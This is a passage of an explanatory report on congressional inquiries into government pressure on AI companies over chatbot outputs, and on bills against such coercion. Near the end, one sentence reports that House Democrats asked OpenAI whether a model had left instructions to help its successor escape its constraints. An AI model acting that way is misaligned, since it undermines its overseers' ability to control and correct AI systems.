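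Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited the government as a reason for testing its models for political bias. Journalists were more suspicious, partly because David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Roytburg (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement in that context in the Fortune article *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, but Fortune later corrected the article's account of when and why the training began. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, long before Trump's order or Jordan's letters to the sixteen companies. The Decoder still thought the move toward such tests was "likely tied" to the order, though it acknowledged that Anthropic does not say so.

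The order came too late to be the origin of Anthropic's training, but it could still have been a reason to publish a test in November 2025. Companies that wanted federal contracts could use such results, and a month later Vought gave paired political prompts as an example of the tests an agency could ask about. The case that Trump influenced these companies is much like the committee's case that Biden influenced Gemini, so anyone persuaded by one should be persuaded by the other. In both, the government made its wishes known to companies that had something to lose, and no public document connects those wishes to a change in a model.

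### Democratic objections and Republican answers

On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to fight it. Markey did not mention Jordan's AI inquiry in his letters, but he objected more generally to Republicans using "congressional investigations" to change what platforms say (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

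Part of Markey's case was that chatbots are not biased against conservatives. He accused Republicans of a double standard for staying silent when Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". Grok's statement is weak evidence, since chatbots are unreliable sources on their own training, and survey respondents saw Grok as left-leaning anyway. Those respondents included Democrats, so it is hard to dismiss the whole complaint of anti-conservative bias as a Republican error.

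Markey's stronger argument was that the government may not use its power to change a company's political speech, even if the bias is real. By that standard, Biden's officials also acted wrongly if they did what Jordan suspects, a possibility that Markey did not discuss.

Brookings, a think tank, criticised Trump's order, contrasting Biden's concern about AI systems that discriminate unlawfully with Trump's attack on "toxic" diversity policies. It asked whether the new approach invited discrimination. On this view, Biden's requests about bias were an attempt to enforce civil rights, whereas the committee treats that purpose as a cover for censorship.

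The committee had an ally in Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and quoted his testimony in its staff report. He warned a House hearing in February 2024 that a regulatory panic could end with "a small number of Americans deciding for everyone else" which ideas AI may express. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* quotes the warning. It applies to any administration that decides what counts as neutral, though Lukianoff gave it more than a year before Jordan's letters to the sixteen companies and so was not commenting on them or on Trump's order.

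Some Republicans have responded to the charge of partisanship by proposing limits on officials of either party. A Senate Commerce Committee document called on Congress to restrain federal agencies "regardless of who occupies the White House". In March 2026, Trump's policy framework for AI recommended that Congress stop the government from coercing AI companies to alter content for partisan ends. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee that issued the December 2024 report, introduced a bill in June that would let citizens sue federal employees for such coercion.

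*Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from Congresswoman Hageman's office, cites both the staff's report and Trump's order in support of the bill. It credits the staff with finding that Biden's officials were "coercing developers to suppress content", a stronger claim than the staff's evidence supports. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026), Hageman repeated the staff's claim that companies "raced to comply" with the Biden administration's directives.

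Hageman's bill would go further than the existing law on coercion by covering officials who merely encourage a company to alter a model's outputs on the basis of viewpoint or ideology. It would probably have applied to some of the Biden-era requests if they concerned viewpoints. It could also apply to an official who enforces Trump's order by telling a vendor to make its model less sympathetic to critical race theory. The summary from Hageman's office lists no exception for federal purchasing.

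## What did the investigation produce?

As of early December 2026, Jordan's letters to the sixteen AI companies do not appear to have led to any published document, interview, hearing or report on Biden-era pressure over AI models. The committee did get Alphabet to say that Biden officials had pressed it about YouTube videos. It also obtained thousands of documents about European regulators, most of them apparently about social media.

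### What became of the AI requests

The deadline of 27 March 2025 seems to have passed without any company announcing that it had complied or refused. As of July 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's index of letters listed the sixteen requests and nothing later under that heading. This proves little, because the index also omits a subpoena Jordan sent to OpenAI in November 2025. Companies also often hand over documents privately, which an index of outgoing letters wouldn't show.

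Jordan is usually willing to follow a request with a subpoena. On 15 December 2025 he wrote to eight health insurers about fraud, and on 9 February 2026 he subpoenaed all eight, according to the same index. No similar step to enforce the AI requests has come to light in twenty months. The companies may have supplied enough to satisfy him, or he may have moved on. The House Judiciary Committee Republicans were promoting reports on sports broadcasting, Brazilian censorship and the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue on their home page, though a home page shows only some of a committee's work.

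When Hageman introduced her AI censorship bill in June 2026, her office still cited the December 2024 report. She had good reason to cite something newer if the companies had provided it. Jordan also had reason to publish strong evidence quickly, as he did with Alphabet's letter. The committee therefore probably had no evidence of an explicit threat over a chatbot's output by the summer of 2026, although its staff may still have been reading documents.

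### Alphabet's letter and Raskin's reply

The closest thing to a result was a letter that a lawyer for Alphabet sent Jordan on 23 September 2025 in response to the committee's subpoenas. According to Reason, the lawyer wrote that senior Biden officials, including some in the White House, had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" during the pandemic and had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 content that did not break its rules. The lawyer added that Alphabet had "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently", which Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) emphasises.

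Alphabet called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content. It also promised to let creators return to YouTube if it had banned them under COVID-19 and election rules it no longer applies, Caldwell reported in *'UNACCEPTABLE': Google Blasts Biden Admin Speech Policies* (2025), an article for the conservative Daily Signal.

Jordan presented the letter as vindication, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Techdirt argued that it was closer to the reverse, since Google said it had turned the officials down. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't settle whether anyone threatened Google, because a threat can fail. Still, a company that refuses probably wasn't very frightened. Techdirt's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Jordan is a government official too, and Alphabet had announced concessions to conservative creators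 in a letter answering his subpoenas.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied on 30 October in a letter to YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan. He wrote that Alphabet's statement "reads like a coerced confession". The committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees over three years, and Raskin wrote that none of them had testified to "any coercion or undue pressure" from the Biden administration (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2025).

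Raskin quoted six of the 20 witnesses, and the quotations vary in strength. An employee who arranged partnerships with health agencies said plainly that no agency had coerced YouTube into them. A vice president of product management, asked whether any official had threatened the company over COVID-19, answered, "Not that I can recall." Two other witnesses also spoke only of what they remembered. The sixth was a senior manager in government affairs, whose department was the most likely of the six to hear from the White House. Raskin quoted that manager only on when YouTube extended its misinformation policy to vaccines, which was in October 2020, when Trump was president. The date shows that YouTube was restricting such videos before Biden took office, but it isn't evidence of what Biden's officials did later.

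Raskin also contrasted the interviews, in which lying is a crime, with Alphabet's unsworn letter. But the false-statements law he cited also covers written statements to a congressional investigation, which weakens the contrast.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Raskin suggested. Alphabet's lawyer wrote that officials had pressed the company, not that they had threatened it, so employees could truthfully deny coercion. The accounts do conflict over whether there was any pressure, since another vice president answered "No" when asked about officials pressuring the team. Alphabet is more credible on that point, because a product manager might never hear about a call from the White House, and even Techdirt, which is scathing about Jordan, accepts that the outreach took place.

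Raskin suspected that Alphabet was trying to please Trump. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Raskin asked Mohan for the company's communications about the letter and the settlement, and invited him to an interview. The timing is suspicious, but Raskin cited no document linking the letter to the settlement. He inferred pressure from a company's cooperation, much as the committee's staff had done with the voluntary commitments on AI.

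Meta made a more damaging admission at a Senate hearing the day before Raskin wrote. Meta's Neil Potts told senators that the company had changed how it enforced its COVID-19 rules after pressure from the White House, though he insisted that the decisions were Meta's own (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). At the same hearing, Markham Erickson of Google said his company had rejected suggestions that did not fit its policies.

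All of this was about posts and videos. Potts dated the pressure on Meta to 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The testimony makes it easier to believe that Biden's officials would have pressured an AI company, since they had pressured two of the sixteen companies over other content. It doesn't show that any official complained about a chatbot's answer, and Google's account suggests that a large company could refuse.

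### The turn to foreign regulators

Jordan used his subpoena power to investigate a different question, whether foreign governments were making American companies censor Americans. He subpoenaed eight companies in February 2025 and Reddit in April. On 5 November he subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025).

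The subpoena treated ChatGPT as a "very large online platform" under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act reserves that category and its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jordan was also worried about rules in Britain and Brazil. He argued that companies tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so an EU demand can change what Americans can read.

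This partly enforced the request of March 2025, which had also covered exchanges with foreign governments. OpenAI was now legally obliged to show Jordan what European officials had asked of it. But the request had mainly concerned OpenAI's exchanges with the Biden administration, and handing those over apparently remained voluntary.

On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies to remind them that their subpoenas were still in force, in response to press reports that EU officials had begun using an encrypted app with self-deleting messages. The House Judiciary Committee (2026) told TikTok to preserve and produce even those messages. The committee's list of recipients included OpenAI and xAI. xAI replaced X Corp., which was on the earlier lists, probably because it had bought X in March 2025 and not because the committee had opened a new inquiry into Grok.

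These subpoenas produced results. The committee's staff drew on the documents for two reports, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Two of the documents in the second report are the kind of evidence that the committee lacks for AI:

- In internal emails of June 2023, Google staff wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining the EU's nominally voluntary initiatives.
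- In a summary of changes to its worldwide rules in March 2024, TikTok described them as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act".

The Google emails show that a company felt compelled to join a scheme that regulators called voluntary. The staff suspect the same thing happened with the Biden White House's AI commitments. TikTok's summary connects a government's demand to a specific change in a company's rules. The parallel is imperfect because the Digital Services Act is a binding law with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, while no such law backed the AI commitments.

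Little of the published material concerns chatbots. The company documents in the second report's executive summary come mostly from TikTok, Google and Meta. AI comes up there as something people post on social media. One example is the EU's election guidelines, under which platforms should reduce the reach of AI-generated disinformation. The summary mentions OpenAI only as a recipient of a subpoena, which the company received three months before the report came out. What OpenAI handed over, if anything, is not public.

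In a written statement to the committee, the witness Lorcan Price cited an investigation of the chatbot Grok that the European Commission had opened in January 2026. His information came from the Commission's own press release, not from the committee's subpoenas.

### Bills against government pressure

Jordan had justified the AI letters partly by the need for new laws, but Republicans had already introduced, in 2023, the two bills most closely associated with the committee's censorship work. Neither had become law when he wrote to the AI companies. The Free Speech Protection Act, which Jordan sponsored in the House and Rand Paul sponsored in the Senate, would bar federal employees from using their positions to have lawful speech removed from online platforms. The Censorship Accountability Act would let people sue federal employees who violate their First Amendment rights, as they can already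 sue state officials. Hageman's June 2026 bill applies a similar idea to AI.

The bill with the broadest support came from the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced it at the hearing with Google and Meta. He and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on 11 June 2026 as the *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act*, or JAWBONE Act.

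The bill would let victims sue federal agencies and employees for coercing or trying to coerce social media companies, broadcasters and AI providers. It explicitly covers chatbots and attempts to add, alter or remove what they generate, according to *The JAWBONE Act*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) explains that plaintiffs could seek damages even if the company ignored the official. Google's defence that it made its own decisions would therefore not protect an official who had threatened it.

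Unlike Hageman's bill, Cruz and Wyden's JAWBONE Act leaves officials free to encourage a company to change its model. Its text states that "not all government communication to a private speech platform is coercive". A NIST scientist could still suggest a test for racial bias, as long as no threat came with it. This is the better approach because it follows the distinction courts already make between coercion and persuasion.

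The bill would also require agencies to send Congress certain communications with companies. For an inquiry like Jordan's, that could be more useful than the right to sue. If such a rule had covered the relevant officials in 2023, Congress might have received some of their messages to AI companies without asking sixteen companies to search five years of files. But Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said at the October 2025 hearing that a carelessly drafted law of this kind could interfere with legitimate contacts or discourage necessary enforcement.

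The bill's supporters include the American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. Cruz spent the October hearing on Biden's officials, while Wyden gave Trump's threats over late-night television as "the most blatant example" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

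### Democrats take the House

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Jordan will then lose the chair. House subpoenas lapse with the Congress that issued them, so the demands about foreign censorship will end unless the next chair renews them. A Democratic chair has little reason to pursue the AI requests.

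Democrats have said they will mostly investigate Trump's administration. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) puts the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, public corruption and immigration enforcement near the top of their list. On technology, the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

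Democrats have also begun asking about AI companies. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). They wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but could not compel them while Republicans controlled the House. In November, Democrats asked whether outside companies had influenced the Justice Department's position in the copyright dispute involving OpenAI (Fischer, *Scoop*, 2026).

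Raskin is in line to take over from Jordan. His October 2025 letter to YouTube was also a request, because the minority cannot issue subpoenas. From January he could demand the records he requested about Alphabet's letter and its settlement with Trump, and use the committee's powers to investigate whether a Republican administration had pressured a technology company.
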